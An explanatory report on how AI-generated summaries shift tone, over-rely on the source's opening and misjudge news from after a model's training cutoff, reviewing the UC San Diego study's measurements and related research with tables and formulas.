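# Sentiment shift, primacy bias and post-cutoff errors in AI summaries and news fact-checks

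## How a language model can pass altered content to a reader

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what is likely to come next. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of the program's internal numbers until it predicts well across a huge collection of writing. People use chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, to shorten long documents and to check whether something they have heard is true. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

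People who ask for a summary usually want to avoid reading the original, so they can't easily notice where the two differ. The summary may show a sentiment shift, meaning its overall tone (positive, neutral or negative) differs from that of the source, or primacy bias, meaning it relies too heavily on the source's opening. When asked about news, a model can also give a wrong verdict on an event later than anything in its training data. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured all three failures in one study at the University of California San Diego, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*.

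### From a review to a shopper

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same study, reprints a customer's review of a Samsung tablet, about 220 words long, and a summary of it by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The customer first praises the price, the wallpapers and the apps, then complains that 8 GB of storage is barely enough. The customer also says that the tablet can be very fast and is light and attractive, but sends it back in the end.

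On a shopping site, software would paste this review into the model's prompt (the text a model receives as input) with an instruction to summarise it, then show shoppers the result. The summary here has 45 words, about a fifth of the review's length. It keeps the customisation, apps, storage, connection problems, battery drain and return, but drops the speed, weight and looks. The customer had connection problems only "from time to time" and still enjoyed the tablet most of the time, but the summary lists the problems as a drawback without either qualification.

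Nothing in those 45 words is false, but GPT-4o-mini, which the team used as a model judge (a language model that labels or grades the output of another), labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. A summary can change the tone of its source just through what it selects. One could also defend the summary, since returning a product is arguably a negative verdict on it. In that case, the review's "neutral" label is doubtful.

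A summary can also change a review's emphasis. If a review begins with praise and ends with complaints, a summary that draws mainly on the beginning will show the shopper mostly praise. The tablet summary does not have this fault, because its last sentence comes from the last lines of the review.

A summary can also get a fact wrong. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the hypothetical example of a news article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of analysts' expectations. The summary repeats the revenue figure correctly but says the company exceeded expectations. Checking the article would quickly reveal the error, but someone reading only the summary has no reason to check.

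### From a news question to a verdict

Suppose someone hears that a parliament has passed a certain law and asks an assistant whether this is true, without supplying a document. Unless the assistant first searches the web, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. Its training data contain nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Alessa and colleagues give March 2023 as the cutoff for Llama-3-8B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, so that model could not have learned in training that a law passed in May 2025.

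A model that lacks the information to give a verdict should abstain, but models often answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training and standard tests that reward lucky guesses and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the UC San Diego study, the basic instruction told the model to reply only "True" or "False", which left it no option to abstain. Abeer Alessa, the study's first author, described the typical result in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*: the model may report that an event never occurred when it occurred after training had ended.

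The user gets a one-word answer that doesn't show whether the model had any information to support it. That answer can be factually wrong, but one word leaves little room for changes in tone or emphasis.

### With a source text and without one

Both paths can lead to what researchers call a hallucination, which here means model output stated as fact that neither the source text nor the world supports. According to Liu and colleagues, machine-translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a document, the word came to cover false statements in general.

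To cover these uses with one definition, Liu and colleagues require an evaluator to specify a reference world (what counts as true for the task), a view (the part of that world available to the model) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. For a summary, the reference world and the view are both the full source text. When a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference world is the official record and the view is empty. If the model answers "Haruki Murakami", the answer is false (the winner was Jon Fosse) but contradicts no text the model was given.

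Failures in summaries and failures on recent news need separate treatment because they have different causes. A sentiment shift or a primacy bias is a departure from a text in the model's prompt, so anyone can check for it by comparing the two texts, even without knowing the subject. A wrong verdict on a post-cutoff claim, meaning a claim about an event later than the model's training cutoff, occurs because the model has no text about the event. Showing that the verdict is wrong requires checking it against what happened. Retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model before it answers, supplies the missing information in the news case. It doesn't help with a summary, because the source was already in the prompt. Retrieval also gives the model a source text for the news question, which it can misread or slant.

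The definition from Liu and colleagues does not cover summaries that are slanted but contain no false claims. The tablet summary, for example, would pass their test. Tone and emphasis therefore need to be measured separately.

Researchers also disagree about whether every wrong verdict on recent news is a hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) judge hallucination against the prompt and the training data, and treat correctness about the world separately, as factuality. In their example, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 is asked for the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, in 2021. By late 2024 that answer was wrong, since Paris had held the Games that summer, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In their opposite case, a model must answer from a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars. If it replies "Paris",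 it is right about the world but has still hallucinated. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also notes that an answer can be correct yet unfaithful to its evidence, or wrong yet faithful to a misleading source.

The UC San Diego team uses "hallucination" in the looser sense, applying it to wrong verdicts on news from after the model's cutoff. "Post-cutoff error" is the safer name because it leaves open whether the model invented something or was out of date.

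### Bias in the text and bias in the reader

The study's titles speak of cognitive bias, a term from psychology for systematic errors in human judgment. Alessa and colleagues invoke four.

- **Framing bias** makes people choose differently when the same options come in different words. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman established it in 1981, in work on choices that described identical outcomes as gains or as losses.
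- **Primacy bias**, in people, is the tendency to give most weight to what comes first. It goes back to experiments on memory for ordered lists, and Jamie Murphy and colleagues studied it in 2006 in the way people click on links.
- **Confirmation bias** is the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes, for which Raymond Nickerson gathered the evidence in a 1998 review.
- **Authority bias** leads people to trust a claim because it comes from an apparent expert. Its classic source is Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, in which participants gave what they took to be electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

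Each alteration in a model's output corresponds to a bias in the reader. A sentiment shift in a summary may trigger framing bias in a shopper. A wrong fact-check verdict about a new law may confirm what a user already thought, and a user with no opinion may accept it because the model seems authoritative.

Researchers can measure a sentiment shift by comparing two texts, without involving readers, but framing bias is a property of people, so finding a shift does not establish the bias. The July 2025 version of the study assumed a link between them, and the December version added a purchase experiment to test it. If a summary omits the complaints at the end of a review, even a shopper without framing bias will be misled, because they can't weigh complaints they don't see.

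"Bias" can also mean a model's own errors of judgment when it makes a decision, which causes confusion. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 language models on 220 decision scenarios written by psychologists and found that every model showed some susceptibility to the eight human biases it covered, with average rates from 17.8% to 57.3%. *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* reports similar tendencies in open models from five families. Such results show how a model answers when the wording or order of a question changes, not how far a summary departs from its source.

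One of the study's peer reviewers objected that a slight change of tone or emphasis may be reasonable editorial judgment rather than a fault. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had picked tasks where such judgment should mostly not apply, because a review summary ought to keep the reviewer's sentiment and all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair, who oversaw the reviewing, accepted this argument for reviews but rejected it for interviews, saying that if all parts were equally valid "there would be no point in summarization". The chair's position is more convincing, because a summary has to rank its material and the important part of an interview may well come first. The sentiment shifts measured in reviews are therefore easier to call errors than the measured reliance on the opening of an interview.

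### The UC San Diego study

The team posted the study on 3 July 2025 as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. A revised version with a new title followed on 30 November and appeared in December in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in Mumbai.

The preprint covers GPT-3.5-turbo, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. After a reviewer asked about other model families, the team added Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. (The number before the B is how many billions of parameters, or internal numbers, a model has.) The texts to be summarized were 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN.

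The preprint describes the review sample as random, but the replies to peer reviewers describe it as the 1,000 longest reviews under a length cap. The shortest of these had at least 790 tokens (the word pieces that models process), or roughly 600 words. The tablet review is much shorter than that. If the replies are right, the review figures come from unusually long reviews.

To test fact-checking, the team collected 2,801 descriptions of political news from after April 2025 from nine outlets, including Reuters, the BBC and the *New York Times*. It used a language-processing program to generate a negated version of each and, according to the replies, checked the negations by hand. For comparison, it also used 2,700 items from 2016 to 2020, before the cutoffs. In the preprint, the team ran this test only on the two Llama models and Phi-3-mini.

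| Headline figure | Preprint, July 2025 | Conference version, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries whose tone differs from that of the source | 21.86% | 26.42% |
| Summaries that favour the opening of the source | 5.94% | 10.12% |
| Wrong verdicts on post-cutoff news | 57.33% | 60.33% |

In the first two rows, the gap between the columns comes entirely from the two added models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. Across reviews and interviews, they changed the tone in 35.5% of summaries on average and favoured the opening in 18.5%. Pooling their results with the unchanged scores of the original four models gives exactly the December figures. In the third row, the later figure looks like a correction rather than a new measurement, because the preprint's table of results already gives 60.33% as the three models' average error on genuine post-cutoff news when the negated items are left out.

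The third row has also been misreported. Live Science reported that AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products, but that figure comes from the political news items.

All six models are small or old by the standards of December 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from early 2023, and the newest, the Qwen model, dates from the summer of 2025. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* classes three of the six as small and only Gemma-3-27B as a large open model. Leading developers have since released several generations of far more capable systems, many of which can search the web. Cutoffs are also later. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is no longer the company's newest model, has a cutoff of August 2025. The team had gathered the study's news items by early July, so the events in them are not post-cutoff events for GPT-5.2.

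The percentages in the table therefore aren't rates for the assistants that most people use now. The direction in which current rates differ is clearer for facts than for tone. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the safety report. But for tone and emphasis, the two most recent models in the study had higher average rates than the four older ones.

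## Sentiment shift in summaries: measurement, rates and causes

### The framing-change rate

To measure sentiment shift, Alessa and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every source text and every summary as positive, neutral or negative, one text at a time. Their framing-change rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of the source:

φ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here n is the number of summaries. For each summary, d is 1 if its label differs from its source's label and 0 if they match. For example, d is 1 for the negative summary of the neutral Samsung tablet review. In a sample of 1,000 summaries, each such mismatch adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

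The rate counts every change of label equally, so it does not measure how far the tone moves. A neutral review summarized as mildly positive counts as much as a warm review summarized as harshly negative. A furious review summarized as mildly negative does not count at all, because the review and the summary are both labeled "negative".

### Rates by model and corpus

| Model | Amazon reviews | NPR and CNN interviews |
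|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The Qwen and Gemma rows come from Alessa and colleagues' replies to their peer reviewers. The preprint's 21.86% is the plain mean of the other eight cells, and the conference version's 26.42% is the mean of all twelve.

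Such a mean depends heavily on which models are included. Phi-3-mini changed the tone of reviews more than twice as often as the other three original models, and without it the preprint's figure would have been 19.0%. Most of the twelve cells are far from both headline figures, so neither figure describes a typical model.

Five of the six models changed the tone of interviews more often than that of reviews. A more likely reason than length is that an interview has at least two speakers, who may have quite different attitudes to the subject. A single label for the whole conversation is then partly arbitrary, and a small change in what the summary includes can change the label. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the reviews were longer, averaging 2,180 tokens against 1,166 for the interviews.

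There is some reason to doubt that the high rates for Qwen and Gemma mean newer models alter tone more. On both corpora, summaries from these two added models also scored as more similar to their sources than summaries from any of the four older models. Newer models may write closer summaries, but longer summaries or a different instruction could also raise the similarity scores, and either might change the tone labels too.

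### Which way the tone moved

For the four original models, Alessa and colleagues also broke the changes down by direction. The figures below are shares of all summaries, and a reversal is a change from positive to negative or vice versa.

| Model and corpus | Positive to neutral | Neutral to positive | Negative to neutral | Neutral to negative | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, reviews | 7.4% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
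| Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | 6.2% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, reviews | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 21.2% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, interviews | 1.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | 2.3% | 2.0% | 9.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, interviews | 2.3% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 2.4% | 2.6% | 13.1% | 7.3% | 0.8% |

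In summaries of reviews, the most common sentiment change is from positive to neutral. Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to play down praise. But the models also play down complaints, since changes from negative to neutral were several times more common than changes from neutral to negative for every model. The figures are shares of all summaries, so without knowing how many positive and negative reviews were in the sample, we can't tell which kind is more likely to lose its tone.

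In interview summaries, nearly all sentiment shifts are between negative and neutral, in both directions. Outright reversals are rare, making up under 1% of interview summaries and at most 4% of review summaries.

The tablet summary is unusual because it turned a neutral review negative. Only about five in every thousand of GPT-3.5-turbo's review summaries did this. An enthusiastic review with a neutral summary would have been a more typical example.

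### How much the judge's own errors add

Even when a summary keeps the exact tone of its source, the judge can mislabel one of the two texts, and the framing-change rate will then count the pair as a shift.

Alessa and colleagues tested three models as candidate sentiment judges on 500 randomly chosen Amazon reviews. Each model predicted a review's star rating from its text. The team counted one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive, and compared the result with the reviewer's own rating. GPT-3.5-turbo was correct 89% of the time, GPT-4-turbo 91% and GPT-4o-mini 92%, so the team chose GPT-4o-mini.

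Each pair needs two labels, and the judge gets 8% of labels wrong. If the errors are independent, exactly one of the two labels will be wrong in 14.7% of pairs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Both labels can also be wrong in different ways, which adds about 0.3 points. The judge would therefore report a change in about 15% of pairs in which the tone had not changed. GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models had rates of 14.5% to 16.0% on reviews, so this calculation, taken alone, suggests that they might not have altered the tone of reviews at all.

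The 15% is only a rough bound, for several reasons:

- The errors may be correlated. If a sarcastic review fools the judge, a summary that keeps the sarcasm may fool it in the same way. The two wrong labels then match, and the pair counts as unchanged. This would make the true noise lower.
- The validation task was different. In the main experiment, the judge had to "classify the framing of this text (Positive, Negative, Neutral)", with no mention of stars. A reviewer may also write three paragraphs of praise and give three stars because delivery was late. The judge would then miss the rating without misreading the text.
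- The 92% is an average, and Amazon ratings lean heavily towards four and five stars. A judge can score well on such a sample and still be poor at recognising neutral texts, yet nearly all the measured shifts begin or end at neutral. This would make the noise higher.
- With only 500 reviews, chance alone could put the judge's true error rate anywhere from about 5.6% to 10.4%, which corresponds to noise of 11% to 19%.

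Comparing the directions of change is a better test of whether judge error explains the shifts. When the tone hasn't changed, the judge is as likely to misclassify the review as the summary, provided it is equally accurate on long and short texts. Noise should therefore produce about as many changes from positive to neutral as from neutral to positive. GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,000 review summaries had 74 changes from positive to neutral and 26 from neutral to positive. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 times.

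Some of the shift in reviews is probably real. Changes from positive or negative to neutral exceeded changes in the opposite direction by 8.2 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.5 for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.6 for Llama-3-8B. If noise runs equally in both directions, it can't account for this difference, and these three models changed the tone of somewhere between 7% and 16% of reviews. For Phi-3-mini, the difference is 25.7 points, far more than the judge's errors would explain.

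The weak point is the assumption that the judge labels reviews and summaries equally well. A summary of a few dozen words has less room for exclamation and anecdote than a review of several hundred. If the judge tends to label any short, plain text neutral, the results will show a drift towards neutral that a human reader might not notice. Asking people to label a few hundred reviews and summaries would settle whether the judge has this bias.

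The interview results are much less certain. Llama-3-8B turned 89 negative interviews neutral and 80 neutral ones negative, a difference consistent with chance. The counts for GPT-3.5-turbo, 112 and 86, are borderline, and only Phi-3-mini shows a clear drift, with 131 against 73. Alessa and colleagues report no validation of the judge on interviews. If it mislabelled about 13% of the texts, independently each time, those errors alone would produce sentiment-change rates between 22% and 25%, the range found for GPT-3.5-turbo and the Llama models. The judge would have to mislabel roughly a quarter of the texts or more to explain the rates above 40% for Qwen and Gemma. The replies give only totals for those two models, so the directions of their shifts can't be compared.

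A newer judge would reduce the noise without removing it. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini on 500 French product reviews, half positive and half negative. The models labelled between 95.4% and 96.8% correctly, on an easier task with no neutral category. An error rate of 4% would make two independent labels disagree in about 8% of unchanged pairs. All three models mislabelled more of the positive reviews (5.6% to 8.4%) than of the negative ones (0.8%). If an English-language judge has the same weakness, most of its errors will be on positive texts, where most of the review shifts are.

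### Mixed texts and the missing human baseline

One peer reviewer pointed out that many texts, such as the tablet review, mix positive and negative points, while the method gives each text a single label. "Neutral" might mean that a text expresses no opinion or that it expresses two opposing ones, so a summary that dropped every opinion from a mixed review would still count as unchanged. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had added the judge's exact instruction to the paper and that their method was meant to detect broad shifts, not subtle ones. They left a finer measure for later work. Their reply describes the method fairly but doesn't answer the objection, since a mixed text near the boundary can change label without any broad shift.

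Another reviewer said that using one language model to judge others is like asking people to proofread their own writing, because models trained in similar ways may share blind spots. The team replied that it had chosen a different and more powerful model than those under test, to avoid a judge's known tendency to favour its own output. The area chair had no fundamental objection to model judges as long as researchers use them openly and carefully. For this measure, shared blind spots seem less of a worry than inconsistency, because the judge doesn't have to pick the better summary and the comparison with star ratings gives some outside evidence that it can recognise tone.

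The same reviewer asked how often human summarisers change the tone of a text. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study can't show whether models do better or worse than people. They argued that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers aren't feasible, so what matters is whether the models' own rate is acceptable. This is reasonable for a shop deciding whether to publish automatic summaries, but it leaves the cause of the shift open. If people who condensed the same reviews also turned 7% or more of them neutral, the shift would be a result of shortening text rather than something peculiar to language models.

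### News summaries in web browsers

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on products in everyday use. The study covered 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets, divided evenly among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning ones. The researchers collected a summary of each article from the built-in assistants of three web browsers, for a total of 41,331 summaries: Google Chrome (Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet.

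A classifier, a smaller program trained to sort texts into categories, labelled each article and summary as negative or not. On average, 34.8% of the negative articles received a more neutral summary, while 8.8% of the neutral articles received a more negative one. These percentages can't be compared directly because the two groups differ in size. Xia and colleagues also ran a statistical test comparing how many texts moved each way, and found significantly less negativity in the summaries than in the articles.

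Like the San Diego judge, a classifier mislabels some texts, and its errors can look like changes of tone. If it were wrong 8% of the time, independently for each text, its two labels would disagree for about 15% of pairs whose tone had not changed. The 34.8% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how often the assistants actually softened a negative article, though the direction of the drift is more certain than its size.

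Xia and colleagues used a language model to grade anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong, and the results differ a good deal between emotions and between products:

| Browser | Angry articles with a less angry summary | Fearful articles with a less fearful summary | Articles without fear whose summary had some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 73% | 27% | 6% |
| Chrome | 53% | 20% | 15% |
| Comet | 42% | 17% | 14% |

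Averaged over the browsers, the assistants toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it into 2.3% of those that didn't. They reduced fear in 21.2% of fearful articles but introduced it into 11.7% of the others, and in Comet the two rates for fear were almost equal. An assistant that removed all emotion equally would not produce this pattern. One possible reason for the difference is that anger in a news article tends to be in quotations and loaded adjectives, which a summary drops, whereas fear often comes from the facts. A two-sentence account of a wildfire may be more frightening than a long article that also describes the evacuation plans.

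The softening also differed by party. About 41% of the articles favourable to Republicans received a more neutral summary, against 23% of the articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the shares were similar, at 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues looked at examples and suggest that the gap may reflect how the source articles express their views. For instance, open praise for a politician is easier to cut than criticism that consists of reported events.

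As in the San Diego study of reviews, tone mostly moves towards neutral. These results don't give a framing-change rate comparable to the 26.42% figure, because Xia and colleagues report negative and neutral articles separately and use a different classifier on a different kind of text. Edge and Comet also differ from each other, so there is no single rate for AI summaries, even among products available at the same time. Developers have since released newer models.

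### Preference training as a proposed cause

Mikhail Krasitskii and three colleagues at the Instituto Politécnico Nacional in Mexico City argue that summarisers drift towards neutral because of the way developers train models to please people. They make this argument in two 2026 papers, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (June) and *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (August).

The training they describe has three stages. First, the model learns to imitate summaries written by people, and the result is called the supervised model. Next, people choose the better summary from each of many pairs, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each summary a score. Finally, the supervised model writes many summaries, and an algorithm adjusts it to raise their scores.

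Left unchecked, the last stage tends to go wrong, because the summariser can find odd texts that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. The training aims to make the following quantity, J, as large as possible:

J = average of { R(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) }

In this formula, x is the source text, y is the model's summary, and R(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that summary, and π₀(y|x) is the supervised model's probability for it. β sets the strength of the penalty. If both models give a summary the same probability, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. If the model in training is twice as likely as the supervised model to write it, the logarithm is about 0.69, and a β of 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.07. The average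 of the logarithm over summaries is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so this term is usually known as the KL penalty.

Krasitskii and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They measured flatness by sentiment variance. A classifier scores each text's sentiment, and the variance is the average squared distance of those scores from their mean. It is high when some summaries are strongly positive and others strongly negative, and near zero when all are neutral. Unlike the framing-change rate, it doesn't compare each summary with its own source, so a model could reverse the sentiment of every text without changing the variance.

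Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative method that learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. It also uses a number, β, to tie the new model to the supervised one.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | none | 0.210 |
| Reward model and KL penalty | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| Reward model and KL penalty | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| Reward model and KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.073 |
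| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 |

Every model with preference training has a lower variance than the supervised model. The abstract gives the reduction as 30–40%, but it was 12%, 42% and 65% in the three settings with a KL penalty. Variance is based on squared distances, so the 42% fall, from 0.210 to 0.121, means that the typical distance from the mean shrank by only about 24%. In a small test, three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and also found those from the supervised model more expressive, with an average score of 3.4 against 2.1 after preference training.

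### Whether the penalty is to blame

Krasitskii and colleagues consider the KL penalty the main cause. They argue that it discourages rare and unpredictable words, including many emotional words.

To support this, they split each training update into the parts due to the reward, the penalty and clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change the model. They then moved in 50 small steps from the supervised model's internal numbers to the final model's, adding up how much each part raised or lowered the probability of the 10% of words with the strongest sentiment. A negative total means that the part pushed those words out of the summaries.

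The June paper attributes 62% of the suppression to the penalty, 28% to the reward and 10% to clipping. The August paper attributes about 82% to the penalty, but this figure seems to measure something different. The corresponding figures for the reward and clipping are 58% and 75%, so the three can't be shares of one total. Each is paired with a positive figure that brings it to 100%, so the 82% appears to be the portion of the penalty's own influence that was negative. If so, it doesn't show how much of the overall suppression came from the penalty.

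A deeper problem with the argument is that the penalty is for departing from the supervised model, which has the highest variance in the table. A stronger penalty should therefore keep the summaries closer to that model and their variance closer to 0.210. A rare word incurs no penalty if the supervised model would have used it just as often.

The mathematics makes this precise. For a fixed reward, the model that maximises J gives each summary a probability proportional to

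π₀(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

If a bland summary scores 0.1 more than an emotional one, ideal training with β at 0.05 multiplies the odds in favour of the bland summary by about 7.4. With β at 0.20, the factor is only about 1.6. As β grows further, the factor approaches 1 and the trained model approaches the supervised one. Yet in the table the variance falls from 0.184 to 0.073 as β rises from 0.05 to 0.20, and the DPO results move in the same direction. The June paper has the same trend on a different scale, with values of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44.

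The penalty is an unconvincing cause because neither paper explains why a tie to a more expressive model should make summaries less expressive. This holds even though variance could in principle dip before it recovers at larger values of β, and real training never quite reaches the ideal solution. The June attribution figures weaken the case further, because they show that the reward on average raises the probability of both positive and negative words. If the reward favours emotional words and the penalty only pulls the model back towards its starting point, variance should not end up below its starting level.

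The August paper's discussion offers a better explanation, which is that people disagree about emotional wording. If half the annotators like the phrase "deeply concerning" and half find it overdone, while hardly anyone minds a plain statement of fact, a reward model that learns from all of them may score the plain statement higher. Training will then push the summariser towards plain statements. This would also explain why variance falls under DPO, which learns from the same kind of choices. But if the explanation were correct, a stronger penalty should preserve tone, and the tables show the opposite, so the published results don't confirm this explanation either.

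Other details in the two papers are also reasons for caution. The June paper defines sentiment variance as the spread of scores within one text, and the August paper defines it as the spread across a whole dataset, yet both report identical figures, to three decimal places, for their proposed remedy. The August paper says that suppression is strongest in languages such as Finnish and Hungarian, which express much of their meaning through word endings. But in its table, both languages have higher variance than English after training, and the table gives no values from before training for comparison.

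The June paper does compare summaries with their sources, and sentiment variance drops from 0.72 to 0.54 in English and from 0.64 to 0.40 in Hungarian. Part of that drop probably came from how the team selected source texts. They kept only texts with a clear positive or negative tone, and almost any summary of such texts will look milder. The texts in other languages were also machine translations, which may have altered the tone before any model summarised them.

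### A weaker penalty on emotional words

Krasitskii and colleagues also propose a remedy that acts during training, unlike instructions in the prompt or adjustments to word choice while the model writes. Their sentiment-aware penalty replaces β with

β · (1 − γ · s)

where s is 1 for a word that carries sentiment and 0 for any other word, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.3, emotional words incur 70% of the normal penalty, and with γ at 0.5 they incur half of it.

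In the August paper, standard training with β at 0.10 gave a variance of 0.121. The new penalty raised it to 0.158 with γ at 0.3 and to 0.167 with γ at 0.5, both below the supervised model's 0.210. The team describes this as 18.2% and 21.7% less drift. They don't give the formula, but the figures roughly match the increase in variance divided by the supervised model's variance. ROUGE-L, a standard score for overlap with summaries written by people, fell slightly, from 36.8 to 36.5 and 36.3. The annotators' average rating for expressiveness rose from 2.1 to 2.9.

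Those numbers are encouraging, but the reasoning behind the remedy has the same gap as the diagnosis. A weaker penalty on emotional words lets the reward model shift their use more freely in either direction. This should help if the reward model scores emotional wording higher, but it should make summaries even blander if the model scores bland wording higher, as the disagreement among annotators would suggest. Anyone who wants to use the remedy would first need to check which kind of wording their own reward model scores higher.

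Preference training would explain only part of what Alessa and colleagues measured. It fits the reviews, where praise and complaints both faded, but the researchers didn't compare any model with a version that lacked such training. It doesn't explain the 7% to 9% of interview summaries that went from neutral to negative, unless the judge misclassified most of them.

Models do not flatten tone in every task either. When Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several models to improve argumentative essays and short texts in *CLEAR*, the sentiment scores of the English texts fell, although earlier research had led them to expect a more positive tone. For the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the average fall was 11%, excluding one outlier. This may conflict less with Krasitskii's account than it appears to, because a text with a positive score could lose 11% of it and end up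 closer to neutral. The German texts are harder to reconcile with that account because their tone became much more positive.

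## Primacy bias in summaries: measurement, rates and causes

### The primacy score

A summary can match the tone of its source and still draw mostly on the first few paragraphs. To measure how often this happens, Alessa and colleagues gave each model a primacy score, which they calculated in four steps:

1. Cut the source text into three parts of equal length.
2. Use a separate program, multilingual-E5, to turn each third and the summary into a vector. A vector here is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
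3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the summary's vector and the vector of each third. This number is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.
4. Count the summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeds its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05.

The primacy score is the share of summaries that meet this condition. For two vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

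cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| · |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + …

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for praise and one for complaints. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers with no plain meaning. In this example, a review begins with praise, turns to complaints and ends with a mixture of both.

| Text (invented) | Vector | Length | Similarity to the summary |
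|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | (4, 3) | 5 | |
| First third | (12, 5) | 13 | 63/65 = 0.97 |
| Middle third | (5, 12) | 13 | 56/65 = 0.86 |
| Last third | (3, 4) | 5 | 24/25 = 0.96 |

The first similarity exceeds the middle one by 0.11, so this summary counts as biased.

### Rates by model and corpus

The table gives the primacy scores and the average similarity of the summaries to each third of their sources. The Qwen and Gemma figures again come from Alessa and colleagues' replies to reviewers.

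| Model and corpus | Primacy score | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, reviews | 7.6% | 0.848 | 0.826 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | 7.4% | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| Llama-3-8B, reviews | 7.0% | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 5.4% | 0.836 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-4B, reviews | 19.6% | 0.921 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Gemma-3-27B, reviews | 23.7% | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
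| GPT-3.5-turbo, interviews | 6.1% | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.820 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | 5.1% | 0.851 | 0.837 | 0.832 |
| Llama-3-8B, interviews | 4.0% | 0.847 | 0.834 | 0.828 |
| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 4.9% | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-4B, interviews | 13.0% | 0.898 | 0.879 | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-27B, interviews | 17.6% | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.868 |

In every row, the summaries are on average closest to the first third. The average gap between the first and middle thirds is at most 0.028, below the threshold of 0.05, so the primacy score counts only the most lopsided summaries.

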